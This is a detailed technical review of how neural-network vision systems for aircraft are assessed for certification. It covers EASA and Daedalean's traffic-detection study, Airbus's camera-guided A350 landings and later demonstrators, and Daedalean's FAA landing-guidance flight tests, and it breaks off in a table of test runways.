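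If traffic detection is lost without warning, the display may show an empty sky while another aircraft approaches. A pilot looking outside may still see the aircraft in time, so the failure is graded hazardous. In the autonomous aircraft, nobody is looking outside. The assessment also gives no credit to air traffic control, which may not be available in this airspace, or to other avoidance equipment, which may not detect an aircraft without a transponder. The failure is then graded catastrophic because nothing is left to prevent the collision.

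Full autonomy also makes false positives much more serious. A pilot who sees a warning about an aircraft that isn't there will probably look, find nothing and carry on. A flight computer might dive to avoid it close to the ground, which is why undetected wrong output is catastrophic even when no other aircraft is nearby. Developers of an advisory system can lower the detection threshold and accept some false alarms, but in an autonomous system both false alarms and missed aircraft can be catastrophic.

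The grades for the advisory use are milder because the table's notes assume that flight crew with the system "do not reduce their alertness to potential hazardous traffic". This assumption is doubtful. A pilot who has flown 500 hours with a display that found every aircraft first has good reason to look out less, and more reason the better the system works. If the pilot stops looking, an unannounced loss with a threat present has the same outcome as in the autonomous aircraft, and the hazardous grade is too low. Testing the assumption would require observing pilots who have used the system for months. EASA and Daedalean discussed human factors during the project but left them out of the report.

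The rows for unannounced failures are also the ones that matter most for a neural network. A broken camera or stopped computer is easy to detect and announce, but a network that misses a dark helicopter against a dark hillside is still running normally, so the health indicators show no fault.

The study covers aeroplanes in the heaviest of the FAA's four classes of small aircraft. In that class, a failure classed as hazardous normally requires a target rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour and assurance level B. So even the advisory version could break EASA's current rule against learned components at levels A and B, unless the rest of the design justifies a lower level for the network.

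### Spotting unfamiliar images

The statistical guarantees from the first study do not cover out-of-distribution images, which are unlike those the system was developed for, so the system should recognise such images and warn that its output is unreliable. Recognising them is difficult because a 512 × 512-pixel colour tile consists of 786,432 numbers. Real photographs occupy a tiny, irregular part of the space of possible tiles, and nobody can describe the boundary of that part. Most of the methods that Cima and colleagues survey reduce the image to a few numbers and check those.

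The simplest check uses quantities the aircraft already measures, such as altitude, speed, location and time of day. It is easy to understand, but it covers only what someone thought to list.

The system can measure image quality from the image itself. Brightness and contrast reveal over- or underexposure, and entropy, which measures how varied the pixel values are, indicates how much texture there is. The system should compute these measures for separate parts of the image, because glare can hide an aircraft in one corner while the average brightness stays normal. Correcting the image first doesn't solve the problem, because software can brighten a dark image to the usual level but can't restore detail that the camera never recorded.

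An autoencoder can detect differences that nobody listed. It is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. If it has trained only on familiar images, it tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large discrepancy is a warning sign. However, people can't easily interpret the code. Developers can also train several detectors and treat disagreement between them as a warning.

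When a check reduces images to a few numbers, unusual numbers mean that the images are unusual, but unusual images can still have ordinary numbers. For example, an image of a drone with a completely new shape, in a clear sky at noon, has ordinary brightness, contrast and altitude. Cima and colleagues therefore ask developers to estimate how often an out-of-distribution image would pass unnoticed. This is the right estimate to ask for, but it is hard to see how developers could make it. They would need a representative sample of the unfamiliar images that will occur in service, and if they had one, they could simply train on it.

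Conditions that are harmless separately can also be harmful in combination. *AutoODD* (2025) addresses hidden failures of this kind in AirTrack, an aircraft detection and tracking system. It uses a language model to generate test scenes with different weather, light and backgrounds, animates them with recorded aircraft tracks, and searches for combinations in which the system fails. A monitor that checks each condition against its own range would pass all of those scenes.

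A deeper objection is that a network may handle an unfamiliar image correctly and fail on an ordinary one. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, draw on earlier work showing that out-of-distribution detection is at best a rough proxy for a network's errors. They propose separate monitors for whether the flight is within its operating conditions, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the network is likely to be wrong about the image. Safety depends most directly on the last. They also point out that researchers designed most existing detectors for networks that classify whole images, and very few for networks that find objects within an image, as traffic detection requires.

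### Calibrated confidences

The tracker can use the network's confidences to decide how much weight to give each box, but only if the numbers mean what they appear to mean. A network is calibrated if, for every value p,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p.

Of 1,000 detections with a confidence of 0.7, about 700 should be right and 300 wrong.

Networks do not have this property automatically. They first compute a raw score vᵢ for each category and then convert the scores into numbers that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

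pᵢ = e^(vᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ).

If the scores are 3 for rotorcraft, 1 for fixed-wing and 0 for no object, the confidence in "rotorcraft" is 84%. If training had made all the scores twice as large, the network would give the same answer with 98% confidence. The formula doesn't determine which figure is right. The outputs look like probabilities because they add up to 1, but they would also add up to 1 for a picture of random noise.

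Cima and colleagues cite a 2005 finding that neural networks were usually well calibrated and a 2017 finding that newer ones, with more capacity and different training methods, were not. Developers usually correct poor calibration after training by using the validation images to fit a simple rescaling of the confidences, which leaves the quality of the predictions intact.

Like an average error, though, calibration can hide weak spots. A network can be right on 70% of its 0.7-confidence detections overall but only 40% of those against dark forest, if it does better against the sky. Calibration also means little for out-of-distribution images, because the rescaling was fitted to familiar ones. The confidence score is therefore least reliable when the tracker most depends on it, and it can't replace a check for unfamiliar images.

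### Explaining a detection and a miss

Cima and colleagues distinguish explanations of a whole system from explanations of a single output. Regulators, designers and accident investigators might want either, but a pilot needs an explanation of a single output within seconds.

For the whole system, EASA and Daedalean argue that learning assurance is already an explanation, because experts can inspect the data, follow the development process and check the statistical argument that the network will perform well. They even consider this stronger than any comparable explanation of complex human decisions. This stretches the meaning of "explanation". EASA's own preliminary definition requires understandable information about how an application arrives at its results, whereas a statistical guarantee concerns how often the results are right. Someone could accept every step of the statistical argument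 and still not know which features of an image the network uses.

Saliency maps address that gap by showing which parts of an image influenced the output. One method slides a blank rectangle across the image and records how much the network's confidence in "helicopter" falls at each position. If it falls most when the rectangle covers the helicopter, the network is probably using the right part of the image. In a well-known experiment that the study describes, such a map showed that a classifier was distinguishing wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

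The maps can also mislead. The study describes 2018 tests in which Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from trained and untrained networks. Some widely used methods produced maps that did not depend on what the network had learned. Such a map may outline the aircraft clearly but provide no evidence of what the network has learned. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to set requirements before they choose a method, including that its maps change when the network is untrained or the labels are scrambled.

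The most memorable example comes from Daedalean's own network, which mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotor sits on a tapering, roughly cone-shaped pylon. The pylon's shape is a plausible explanation for the mistake, but the published text describes no experiment that confirms it, such as covering the pylon in pictures of the helicopter or retraining without the R66. Mistaking a cone on the ground for a helicopter is unlikely to endanger a flight, but if the network had learned to treat a triangle as the sign of a helicopter, it might overlook helicopters that don't have one.

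A more recent method checks for this kind of problem inside the network. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, trained a network to locate runway corners in images from two simulators and two satellite sources. They split its internal activity into 512 recurring patterns. They classed patterns that behaved the same way across all four sources as content (such as runway edges) and the others as style (such as haze or colouring). The network's final step placed nearly all its weight on content. This is better evidence than a saliency map because it concerns the whole network instead of one picture. But a pattern can be common to all four sources and still irrelevant to the runway, so the test might not expose a traffic cone.

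A missed aircraft is the failure most likely to cause a collision, and it is harder to explain than a detection. When the system reports traffic, the pilot can look at the small picture beside the track to see whether it contains an aircraft, but when the system reports nothing, there is no picture to show. Cima and colleagues suggest displaying the places where the confidence came closest to the threshold, or finding earlier images that produced similar activity in the network and checking that they were empty too. Either could help an engineer investigate a miss afterwards. Neither would help a pilot in flight, who would have to search the whole sky to check the answer and would then no longer need the system.

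### The dispute over safety monitors

Nobody can rule out misses in advance, so engineers might accept an imperfect network and surround it with simpler components they can trust. The standards organisation ASTM described such a design in F3269-17, a 2017 standard for unmanned aircraft. A monitor checks the complex function, and when a safety limit is at risk, a switch transfers control to a simple recovery function. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and recovery function to strict requirements, which allows them to apply less strict ones to the complex function. EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

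Cima and colleagues agree that the design can work, citing an experimental aircraft that used a neural network to taxi along a runway centreline. Its monitor could stop the aircraft if satellite and inertial navigation showed it straying too far, or if a conventional vision program's output conflicted with the network's. But they argue that the design cannot generally replace assurance of the network itself.

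Recovery is one difficulty, because an aircraft in flight can't stop as a taxiing aircraft can, and a turn away from traffic is safe only if the traffic's position is known. Even for a taxiing aircraft, stopping on an active runway has its own dangers.

The monitor is an even bigger problem, because it would have to detect an aircraft to determine that the network had missed it. A monitor that could do so reliably would be at least as complex as the network and just as hard to certify, so the developers would do better to put the effort into the network. Switching between systems can also create failures that neither has alone. Even a perfect monitor would only detect the network's failures, without making them less frequent. The study concludes that the network, tracker and out-of-distribution check should together receive a high assurance level, and that adding a safety monitor cannot lower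 that level.

The argument about missed aircraft is convincing, but it is less convincing for other errors, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, a short conventional program can test whether four proposed runway corners form a shape that a flat rectangle could produce when seen from some position in the air. This kind of monitor won't find every error, but it doesn't need a second neural network.

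The study's hazard table also shows the value of monitoring. With a pilot on board and a threat present, losing the function is hazardous without a warning but minor with one, so a monitor that detects the loss lowers the grade by two steps. The objection that a monitor can't keep the function working is therefore weak in this case. It is much stronger for an autonomous aircraft, where the same warning lowers the grade by only one step, from catastrophic to hazardous. Cima and colleagues don't reject monitors altogether. They call their own out-of-distribution check a runtime safety monitor, and leave to future work whether a separate monitor could earn some credit. The remaining dispute is over how much a developer may relax the requirements on the network because a monitor is present.

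Dario and colleagues (2026) argue for monitors as a safeguard in addition to testing before flight. But they accept that traditional monitors, which compare a measured state with a safety rule, are hard to apply to vision because there is no straightforward way to find out what is in the image without the network. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that a monitor can detect a violation only if it has access to the relevant state. If a network overlooks an aircraft, a monitor that receives only the network's output has no detection to check.

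The network's internal activity might reveal when its output is unreliable. Valentin and colleagues built a monitor that checks whether their runway network has detected enough of the patterns it needs, and discards the output otherwise. The monitor uses only 34 of the 512 patterns. On an artificial data set, it scored 0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good cases from bad. That score alone doesn't determine how many failures the monitor would miss at a tolerable rate of false alarms. The method also suits runways better than traffic. A runway should be present on an approach, so its absence from the network's activity is suspicious, but most of the sky is usually empty, so the absence of aircraft is not suspicious in itself.

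A safety net avoids all of the study's objections, but only for a different kind of task. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applies one to simplified collision-avoidance logic, which receives the position and movement of another aircraft and selects a manoeuvre. A large table already contains the correct manoeuvre for every combination of input values, taken at fixed steps. The researchers trained networks to imitate the table, tested them on every entry, and stored each wrong answer with its correction in a smaller table. In flight, the system checks the corrections first and uses the network only if it finds none. For horizontal manoeuvres, the networks were correct on 99.65% of entries on average, and the networks and corrections together took up 4.76 MiB. For vertical manoeuvres, the figures were 97.77% and 222.83 MiB. According to the paper, a version using only tables would need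 at least 4 GiB.

Here the monitor searches a list and the recovery uses a stored answer, so both are simple. Even a poor network would be safe, though the list would be longer. The guarantee covers only inputs at fixed steps, and the system rounds any input in between to the nearest step. The guarantee also requires a complete table of right answers, which has about 36 million entries for the vertical logic. Nobody has such a table for camera images. The network also can't correct errors from a camera upstream of it, so if the camera gives the wrong position, the system will look up the manoeuvre for that wrong position.

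### Conclusions and withheld sections

EASA announced that the study had reached a conclusion on implementation, explainability and safety assessment. On implementation, Cima and colleagues propose basing the guarantee on the converted network's errors, measured on the flight computer, instead of on the original network's. This works because the usual statistical bounds depend on the data and the type of network, not on how the developers arrived at the weights. They warn that flight hardware is not built to process large data sets, but at six images a second, a test set of 72,500 images would take less than four hours. The choice of hardware is a bigger obstacle. An appendix explains why Daedalean prefers configurable chips to graphics processors. Cima and colleagues could add it only in January 2024, after the company lifted its confidentiality.

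The study identifies two purposes for explainability: checking during development that the data represent the operating conditions, and helping the pilot judge the output in flight. For safety assessment, it provides the hazard table and the rule that the network needs its own strict assurance.

After this work, EASA and Daedalean considered that they had investigated every step of the W-shaped process, and wrote that developers could start submitting applications. The report opens with a disclaimer that nothing in it should create expectations of any future approval.

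EASA and Daedalean also named subjects that they had not addressed. One is retraining after approval. If Daedalean retrained the network to correct the traffic cone error, any of the weights might change, and the new network could fail on images that the old one handled well. The study does not settle how much of the original evidence would still count. Another subject is proportionality, meaning how far a developer may reduce the work when less is at stake, which matters a good deal to a small company selling an advisory display for light aircraft. The study also leaves out networks that keep learning in service and networks with a memory of earlier images.

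The public version of the chapter on the traffic system omits the parts that would connect the hazards to the design. These include the analysis of how the tracker handles the network's errors, and the fault trees, which trace each failure condition back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. Without them, outsiders can see how serious a missed aircraft would be but can't check whether the system would miss one rarely enough. The stated reason for the omission is confidentiality, which is plausible because Daedalean was preparing to sell such systems for existing light aircraft and helicopters with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, according to Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project*.

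The assignment of assurance levels is missing too, so the public can't tell whether the network in the advisory version was assigned level B or a lower level. This gap also weakens the case against safety monitors, because Cima and colleagues refer readers to the section on full system integration for an example of assigning assurance levels without relying on a monitor, and that section is also confidential.

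## Airbus's flight demonstrations on the A350

EASA and Daedalean published an assurance argument without flight results, whereas Airbus landed an airliner using cameras and image recognition but published very little that would let an outsider judge how reliable the system was.

The Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing project (ATTOL) ran from June 2018 to June 2020 under Airbus UpNext, a subsidiary that builds technology demonstrators. *ATTOL Project Completion* (Airbus, 2020) lists the other participants as Airbus's own engineering teams, Airbus Defence and Space, Airbus China, Acubed's Wayfinder project, and ONERA, the French aerospace research agency. Airbus first planned to use an A320, according to AirInsight, but fitted the system to the much larger A350-1000.

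Automatic landing already existed, but it required CAT III equipment, the most capable form of ILS. According to Acubed, Airbus airliners use nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have any ILS and fewer than 100 have CAT III. ATTOL aimed to land aircraft automatically without guidance equipment on the ground.

### The take-offs and landings

The first automatic take-offs took place at Toulouse-Blagnac airport on 18 December 2019, when two pilots and three test engineers made eight in four and a half hours. According to the test pilot Yann Beaufils (Airbus, 2020), the pilots lined up on the runway, engaged the autopilot while waiting for clearance, and moved the throttle levers to the take-off setting. The aircraft then accelerated along the centreline and raised its nose at the speed the crew had entered. The pilots monitored it with their hands off the controls, though New Atlas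 reported that Airbus's video showed one hand hovering over the stick.

Take-off is easier than landing for a camera-based system. The aircraft starts on the centreline with the markings directly ahead, and the system only has to keep it straight. To land, the system must find the runway from miles away and measure how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the descent path.

Airbus demonstrated automatic landing on the A350 in April 2020. Warwick reports in *Airbus A350 Demonstrates Fully Autonomous Vision-Based Landing* that software detected the runway boundary and guided the aircraft down, and that the flight also included automatic taxiing and take-off. Airbus's technology chief, Grazia Vittadini, said the hardest part was "convincing pilots to not do anything", according to Avionics International's *Airbus Concludes ATTOL Project That Featured 'World-First' Automated Takeoffs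 and Landings*.

Airbus made more than 500 test flights. About 450 collected raw video for developing the algorithms, with people flying the aircraft. Another six tested the autonomous functions, with five take-offs and landings each. The December flight had eight take-offs, so it was apparently not one of the six. Airbus did not explain what the remaining flights were for.

### Which parts were learned

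ATTOL's project leader, Sébastien Giuliano, described the equipment in Avionics International's *Airbus ATTOL Project Lead Describes Technology Behind Vision-based A350 Takeoff* (2020). Engineers modified the flight control computer and connected it to new cameras and a separate computer that processed their images. Giuliano said the added hardware was "not an avionics grade platform", so Airbus would have had to move the software to different hardware and verify it again before seeking approval. New Atlas reported that the aircraft also carried radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

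ONERA helped to combine the camera's measurements with "existing parameters" from the aircraft, but Giuliano did not list those parameters in the interview. The omission matters because a good landing is strong evidence for the vision system only if the aircraft depended on it, and inertial sensors alone can keep an aircraft flying smoothly through several seconds of bad images.

Runway perception was the part of the system that used machine learning. Vittadini said that the A350 used the same algorithms as Wayfinder, and Acubed describes a neural network that it developed in collaboration with ATTOL. The network's early layers extract image features that several output stages share. Some stages draw boxes around runways and markings and label them. Others estimate the distance to the runway and the localizer and glide slope deviations that an ILS would provide.

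Acubed's network estimates the deviations directly, whereas Daedalean's system has a separate geometry step that engineers could check with conventional methods. Anyone can check a runway outline by comparing it with the photograph, but nobody can check an estimate of "0.3 degrees too high" just by looking at the image. The network's boxes allow a rough cross-check at best.

Acubed started with only a few landings at Toulouse, and people had marked the runway in a small fraction of the images. It warned that a network trained on one runway would overfit to that runway. Its first remedy was to generate labels automatically. The aircraft records its position and attitude, which determine the camera's position and direction. Software can combine these with the runway's coordinates from satellite imagery to calculate where the runway should appear in each image. The calculation also gives the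 correct distance and deviations, which a person couldn't mark by hand.

If a camera pointed 0.1 degrees lower than the angle used in the software, every label would shift in the same direction. CoDANN I's data requirements rule out this kind of consistent error.

The second remedy was a flight simulator, X-Plane, which Acubed adjusted to match the real camera's resolution, lens and exposure. Its engineers flew simulated approaches to various airports in different weather and at different times of day. They flew some of these well off course to give the network a wider range of deviations to learn from.

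On simulated images, the network reliably detected the runway from several miles away, and its distance estimates were typically within a few percent. The deviation estimates needed "some more work". Acubed pointed out that an error of 0.1 degrees is large when the glide slope scale covers only 0.7 degrees either way. At three nautical miles, 0.1 degrees is about 10 metres of height. On real images, the network did "surprisingly well", but Acubed gave no figure. It is unclear how much the version that landed the A350 had improved on this one.

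### What Airbus has not published

Airbus's completion announcement doesn't report error rates, failures, the weather, the runways or how many times a pilot took over, and it doesn't state that all 30 landings succeeded. It also contains no hazard assessment or assurance argument. Airbus had no duty to publish any of this for an experimental aircraft with test pilots on board, and it may well have the data. But outsiders can't use the flights as evidence of reliability beyond what the count alone supports.

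The number of pilot takeovers would be the most useful of the missing figures. If a pilot corrects the aircraft at 100 feet, the landing is safe but the vision system has failed. Without that number, "completed a landing" could describe either a landing the system flew unaided or one a pilot had to correct.

The 450 video flights don't supply the missing evidence, because Airbus used them to support and fine-tune the algorithms. Airbus could have held some back as a test set, but it has not said whether it did. If it had reserved 90 flights, each with one approach, and the network had found the runway correctly on all of them, they would have provided three times as much evidence about perception as the 30 landings.

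### What 30 landings can show

Suppose that all 30 landings did succeed, and that each had the same independent probability p of failure. The probability of 30 successes in a row is then (1 − p)³⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095.

So the flights are compatible with a failure rate of almost one landing in ten. A system that failed on one landing in 20 would still have about a 21% chance of completing all 30. If one of the 30 landings failed, the highest compatible failure rate rises to about 15%.

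Even these figures are optimistic, because the landings were not independent. The five landings on one flight shared an aircraft, a crew and a set of cameras, and probably had similar weather and light. Counting each flight as one sample gives six samples and a bound of 39%. The correct bound lies between that and the one calculated by treating every landing as independent.

Certification targets are far stricter. The FAA states its targets for large aircraft per flight hour, so comparing them with landing counts requires assuming how often the aircraft lands. The table assumes one landing every five flight hours and shows how many landings without a failure it would take to demonstrate each target with 95% confidence from the number of landings alone.

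| Grade of failure | Target per flight hour | Allowed per landing | Failure-free landings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 600 |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 600 million |

Thirty landings are only a twentieth of the number needed for even the loosest target. Even a developer with a fleet would struggle to make enough flights. In *Ready for takeoff*, a 2023 talk about runway detection at the cargo automation company Xwing, Durand used an illustrative requirement of one failure per 100,000 approaches. Demonstrating this through flights alone would take about 300,000 approaches without a failure. Xwing's piloted cargo fleet made around 400 flights a week, so it would need more than 14 years, without changing the network. Durand proposed searching in simulation for the conditions in which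 the detector starts to fail, then checking the results with test flights.

The A350 flights rule out a system that mostly fails, since one that failed half the time would have about one chance in a billion of landing 30 times in a row. They also tested the network while it was guiding the aircraft, which recorded video can't do. In a recording, a human pilot has already flown the approach, so the network's mistakes don't affect the next image. In flight, an error moves the aircraft, which changes what the camera sees next. A small delay or bias that looks harmless on video can then make the aircraft weave from side to side. Airbus showed that the cameras, network and flight controls could work together in real time on a very large aircraft, which was a real engineering question in 2018.

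Airbus later described ATTOL as a "rapid risk-reduction demonstrator", a kind of project that helps a company decide whether to spend more money on an idea. Vittadini said in 2020 that the next steps were to work out how to certify the technology and integrate it safely.

### Wayfinder and the collection of runway images

Wayfinder grew out of Vahana, an experimental electric air taxi. Wayfinder's chief engineer, Cedric Cocaud, said in Avionics International's *Airbus Wayfinder is Building Autonomy for Urban Air Mobility and Single-Pilot Operations* (2019) that Airbus had formed the group about a year earlier and that it had widened its focus from air taxis to include single-pilot airliners. After ATTOL, the group concentrated on the shortage of training data.

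Acubed collected images with its own Beechcraft Baron 58, a light twin-engine aircraft. It worked mostly on the American west coast at first and announced a nationwide campaign in May 2023. By January 2024, it had covered 100 US airports that A320s use and had more than five million images, according to AIN (2024). People drew the boundaries of the runway, its threshold, centreline and aiming points in selected images, according to Acubed's *The Role of Data Curation and Data Labeling in Vision-Based Machine Learning*.

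Acubed's collection of five million images from 100 airports is much better than a few landings at Toulouse, but the number of airports matters more than the number of images for predicting performance at a new airport. If Acubed trained a network on 80 of the airports, held back 20 chosen at random, and the network worked at all 20, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar airports where it fails would still be about 14%. That result would apply only to American airports, while A320s fly all over the world. The Baron's camera also sees the runway from a different height and at a different speed from an airliner's, so Airbus would need evidence that the network's performance carries over to airliners.

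Cocaud wrote in Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* that a "certifiable" algorithm would need enough data on rare events, even one as unlikely as an elephant on the runway, which had happened at an African airport. Collecting more data can't cover every such event, because more flights over the United States won't produce useful pictures of elephants, and the next obstacle will be something else. Simulated images can help with dangers that someone has thought of. For the others, it may be better to use radar or lidar, which can detect a solid object on the runway without recognising what it is.

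Wayfinder's published work treats certification as a goal. Stoschek's (2025) slides on how Acubed develops AI functions include certification as a stage alongside verification and deployment. Acubed continued to fly small aircraft. Its *Stories & News* lists a July 2025 report that Airbus presented "autonomous flight solutions" with a modified King Air, a twin turboprop, at the Oshkosh air show.

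### DragonFly and emergency landings

Airbus UpNext launched DragonFly in November 2020 and tested it on an A350-1000. Airbus (2023) describes functions for automated emergency diversion, automatic landing and taxi assistance. In a simulated case of crew incapacitation, the aircraft planned a new route that took account of terrain, weather and restricted zones, and communicated with air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. On the ground at Toulouse, the system gave audio warnings of obstacles, helped control speed and guided the crew with an airport map.

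Vision played a smaller part in DragonFly than in ATTOL, because choosing a diversion airport depends mainly on databases, weather reports and planning. Airbus said the systems could identify features in the landscape, and Acubed said it had validated its computer vision for DragonFly, but neither gave the validation criteria or the number of vision-based landings. In the same announcement, Airbus said it was starting another project to prepare the next generation of vision algorithms for landing and taxiing. Airbus said DragonFly was meant to evaluate feasibility and did not mention certification.

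An emergency function might be easier to justify than everyday automatic landing, even though no pilot may be able to check its output. Suppose that once in ten million flight hours, an aircraft has nobody able to fly it. If the system then failed on one emergency landing in 100, the combination would occur once in a billion flight hours, which matches the target for a catastrophic failure. About 300 independent landings without a failure would support a failure rate of one in 100. The calculation holds only if the system never takes control when it shouldn't, which would need separate evidence. Airbus has not published such an argument for DragonFly.

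### Optimate and taxiing

Optimate, the next UpNext demonstrator, was first tested on an electric truck. In May 2024, Airbus (2024) announced tests of automatic taxiing and pilot assistance on the truck, which carried an A350 cockpit, cameras, radar, lidar and satellite positioning. A truck can operate among real aircraft all day far more cheaply than an A350, but it can't reproduce the view from a cockpit high above the ground or the way a large aircraft steers.

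By 2025, the truck had completed more than 150 hours of testing at Toulouse, according to FlightGlobal. It simulated leaving a gate, taxied automatically across the airfield while in contact with the control tower, and tested collision avoidance as if it had an A350's 64.7-metre wingspan. The team then moved the best concepts to an A350 and tested them on the ground in real traffic in March 2025. Optimate's head, Jonathan Rigaud, said that GPS did not give the aircraft's position with enough "robustness and integrity", and that the team was considering quantum-based sensors instead.

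Optimate used cameras among several sensors. Rigaud told Euronews (2026) that the project aimed partly to help pilots in heavy rain or fog, where cameras work poorly, and that AI can help identify whether an object is familiar or something to avoid. Using different types of sensor may also help with certification, because radar may still work in fog that obscures a camera's view. But if one network combines all the sensor data, a mistake in that network can still affect the whole result.

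Airbus planned to finish with a gate-to-gate flight of the A350, including a simulated bad-weather diversion in which the crew would decide whether to accept the new route. FlightGlobal reported early 2026 as the start date for flight tests. In June 2026, Airbus still described the gate-to-gate flight as upcoming, and as the last research step before decisions on industrialisation and certification. Comoglio (2026), in *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*, reports that the project ended after 500 hours of testing on the tarmac. Those hours may be useful evidence about taxiing, but they included no vision-based landings.

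### Vision landing in 2026

Airbus took up landing again with its Vision Landing Application, which it planned to show at the VivaTech trade fair in Paris in June 2026. The software analyses runway features in images from onboard cameras in real time. In *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026), Airbus says it wants an "additional and independent positioning source" to guide pilots or the aircraft, and that this could bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment.

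Independence would help meet the strictest targets, but it is not clear how independent the system would be. Matthieu Gallas, who leads Airbus's autonomy work, told Wormald that the system combines cameras with lidar and high-precision satellite positioning (*Airbus's edge-AI vision could help pilots land jets without ground assistance*). If the satellite position contributes to the vision estimate, jamming could corrupt both the estimate and the navigation system it is supposed to check.

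Gallas also said that engineers must have "absolute visibility over all software lines of code" to design certifiable functions. The network's weights are not lines of code, and Airbus has not publicly explained how it would assure them.

Airbus describes the technology as "far from commercial certification", six years after the A350 landed itself at the end of ATTOL's test programme. Gallas attributes the wait to the time needed to mature the technology and gather evidence of its performance, and lists the "relative unknowns" in certification requirements for AI among the remaining difficulties.

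## The FAA test flights of Daedalean's landing system

Daedalean tested its landing system on a light aircraft in Florida on a single day, 31 March 2021, as part of a research project it ran with the FAA from September 2020 to September 2021. Balduzzi and colleagues published charts of every approach and reported many failures, whereas Airbus published almost no measurements after landing an airliner by camera. The FAA released the results of the Daedalean project on 23 May 2022, according to *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (2022), a company press release published by AVweb.

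Daedalean's own staff wrote the account. The FAA sponsored the work and observed the flights, but according to a notice at the front, the conclusions are not necessarily the agency's and are not FAA policy.

### Five goals

The project had five goals:

1. Evaluate Daedalean's neural networks for landing guidance in general aviation, as a low-risk first use of the technology.
2. Test in practice whether the W-shaped process can satisfy the intent of the FAA's certification rules.
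3. Give the FAA experience with neural networks and material for its future policy on machine learning.
4. Find out whether camera guidance can serve as a backup when GPS fails or somebody fakes its signals.
5. Inform future standards, and future requirements for neural networks in "non-required safety enhancing equipment".

Non-required equipment is anything an aircraft can legally fly without. It is an easy place to start, because pilots can carry on as before when it fails, provided they notice the failure.

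A day of flying could test the accuracy of the guidance and provide some evidence of its value as a backup, but it couldn't establish whether a development process satisfies the FAA's intent. Only the FAA can judge that, and Balduzzi and colleagues report no such judgement. The agency has since sponsored research on a much stricter case, a hypothetical network that helps to line the aircraft up with the centreline after touchdown. Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) construct safety arguments for this network in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*.

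### From camera image to guidance

The camera takes six 12-megapixel images a second. A detector network draws a box around each runway it finds. A tracker like the one in Daedalean's traffic detection system offers a runway for selection only after the network has detected it several times. Once the pilot or a flight plan has selected a runway, the software matches it to a database entry containing its name, the coordinates of its two ends, its width and its slope.

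The software then enlarges the box to three times its size, cuts out that part of the image and resizes it to 128 × 128 pixels. A second network reads six quantities from this crop:

- the horizontal and vertical position of the vanishing point, where the two sides of the runway would meet if extended
- three angles that describe how the runway's lines lie in the image, including the angle between its sides
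- the distance in pixels from the vanishing point to the near end of the runway, called the threshold.

An aircraft's pose has six unknowns, three for position and three for rotation, so six quantities are enough to determine it. The network could have located the runway's four corners instead, but trees can hide a corner, and a small error in placing one can cause a large error in the computed height.

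A simplified case shows where the height comes from. Suppose the camera is level, above the extended centreline, and pointing along it. If the runway has width W and its sides form an angle θ in the image, the height h of the camera is

h = W / (2 tan(θ/2)).

For a runway 23 metres wide seen from a height of 100 metres, θ is about 13.1 degrees. If the network overestimates the angle by one degree, the computed height falls to 93 metres. The image provides θ but not W, so the system needs the database to compute the height.

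The second "network" is actually four, with the same design and about 2.25 million parameters each. Daedalean trained them from different random starting weights. Each one estimates the six quantities and outputs another 21 numbers that describe how uncertain those estimates are and how their errors are related. The software averages the four estimates. For any one quantity, it computes the combined variance, the square of the usual measure of spread, as

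σ² = ¼ Σ σₘ² + ¼ Σ (γₘ − γ̄)²,

where γₘ is the estimate from network m, σₘ² is that network's own stated variance, and γ̄ is the average estimate. The first term covers what is hard to measure in the image itself, such as a distant, blurry runway. The second grows when the networks disagree, which may mean that the image is unlike their training data. But four networks with the same design and training data could easily make the same mistake, and their agreement would then make a wrong answer look certain. Balduzzi and colleagues accept that a full assessment would have to rule this out.

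The remaining steps use conventional code. A fixed formula converts the six quantities and the runway width into a pose. A Kalman filter, a standard method of combining noisy measurements with a model of motion, then smooths the successive poses. The system displays how far the aircraft is from the chosen descent path.

### The flight test

Balduzzi and colleagues evaluate the guidance between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. The operating conditions set this range and require daylight and good visibility. The aircraft must also be descending towards the runway at an angle between 2.5 and 8 degrees, within 5 degrees of the centreline, and banked by less than 30 degrees. On a three-degree descent, it is about 100 feet up at 0.3 nautical miles. The prototype continued to give guidance down to touchdown, but the published evaluation does not cover that part.

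Avidyne, Daedalean's partner, provided the pilot and an experimental Cessna 182, which had a camera under its right wing. The guidance appeared on a tablet and on Avidyne's cockpit display. The pilot flew the aircraft, so a wrong output did not change the flight path, whereas on Airbus's A350 it could have. Two FAA staff were invited aboard, and others watched by video call. Daedalean asked them to note whether the outline drawn on the image matched the runway, how far away the runway was when the system found it, and whether the system then lost it.

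The version used in the test flights was still in development. Its out-of-distribution detection was switched off because Daedalean hadn't finished it, and its graphics processor was slower than the one planned for the final product. The system's filter also had extra monitoring logic that Balduzzi and colleagues do not describe. The results therefore come from a system somewhat different from the one they analyse in detail.

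The test included runways both in and outside the second network's training data. A runway's number is its compass direction in tens of degrees, and L and R distinguish parallel runways.

| Runway | Width | Training approaches | Test approaches |
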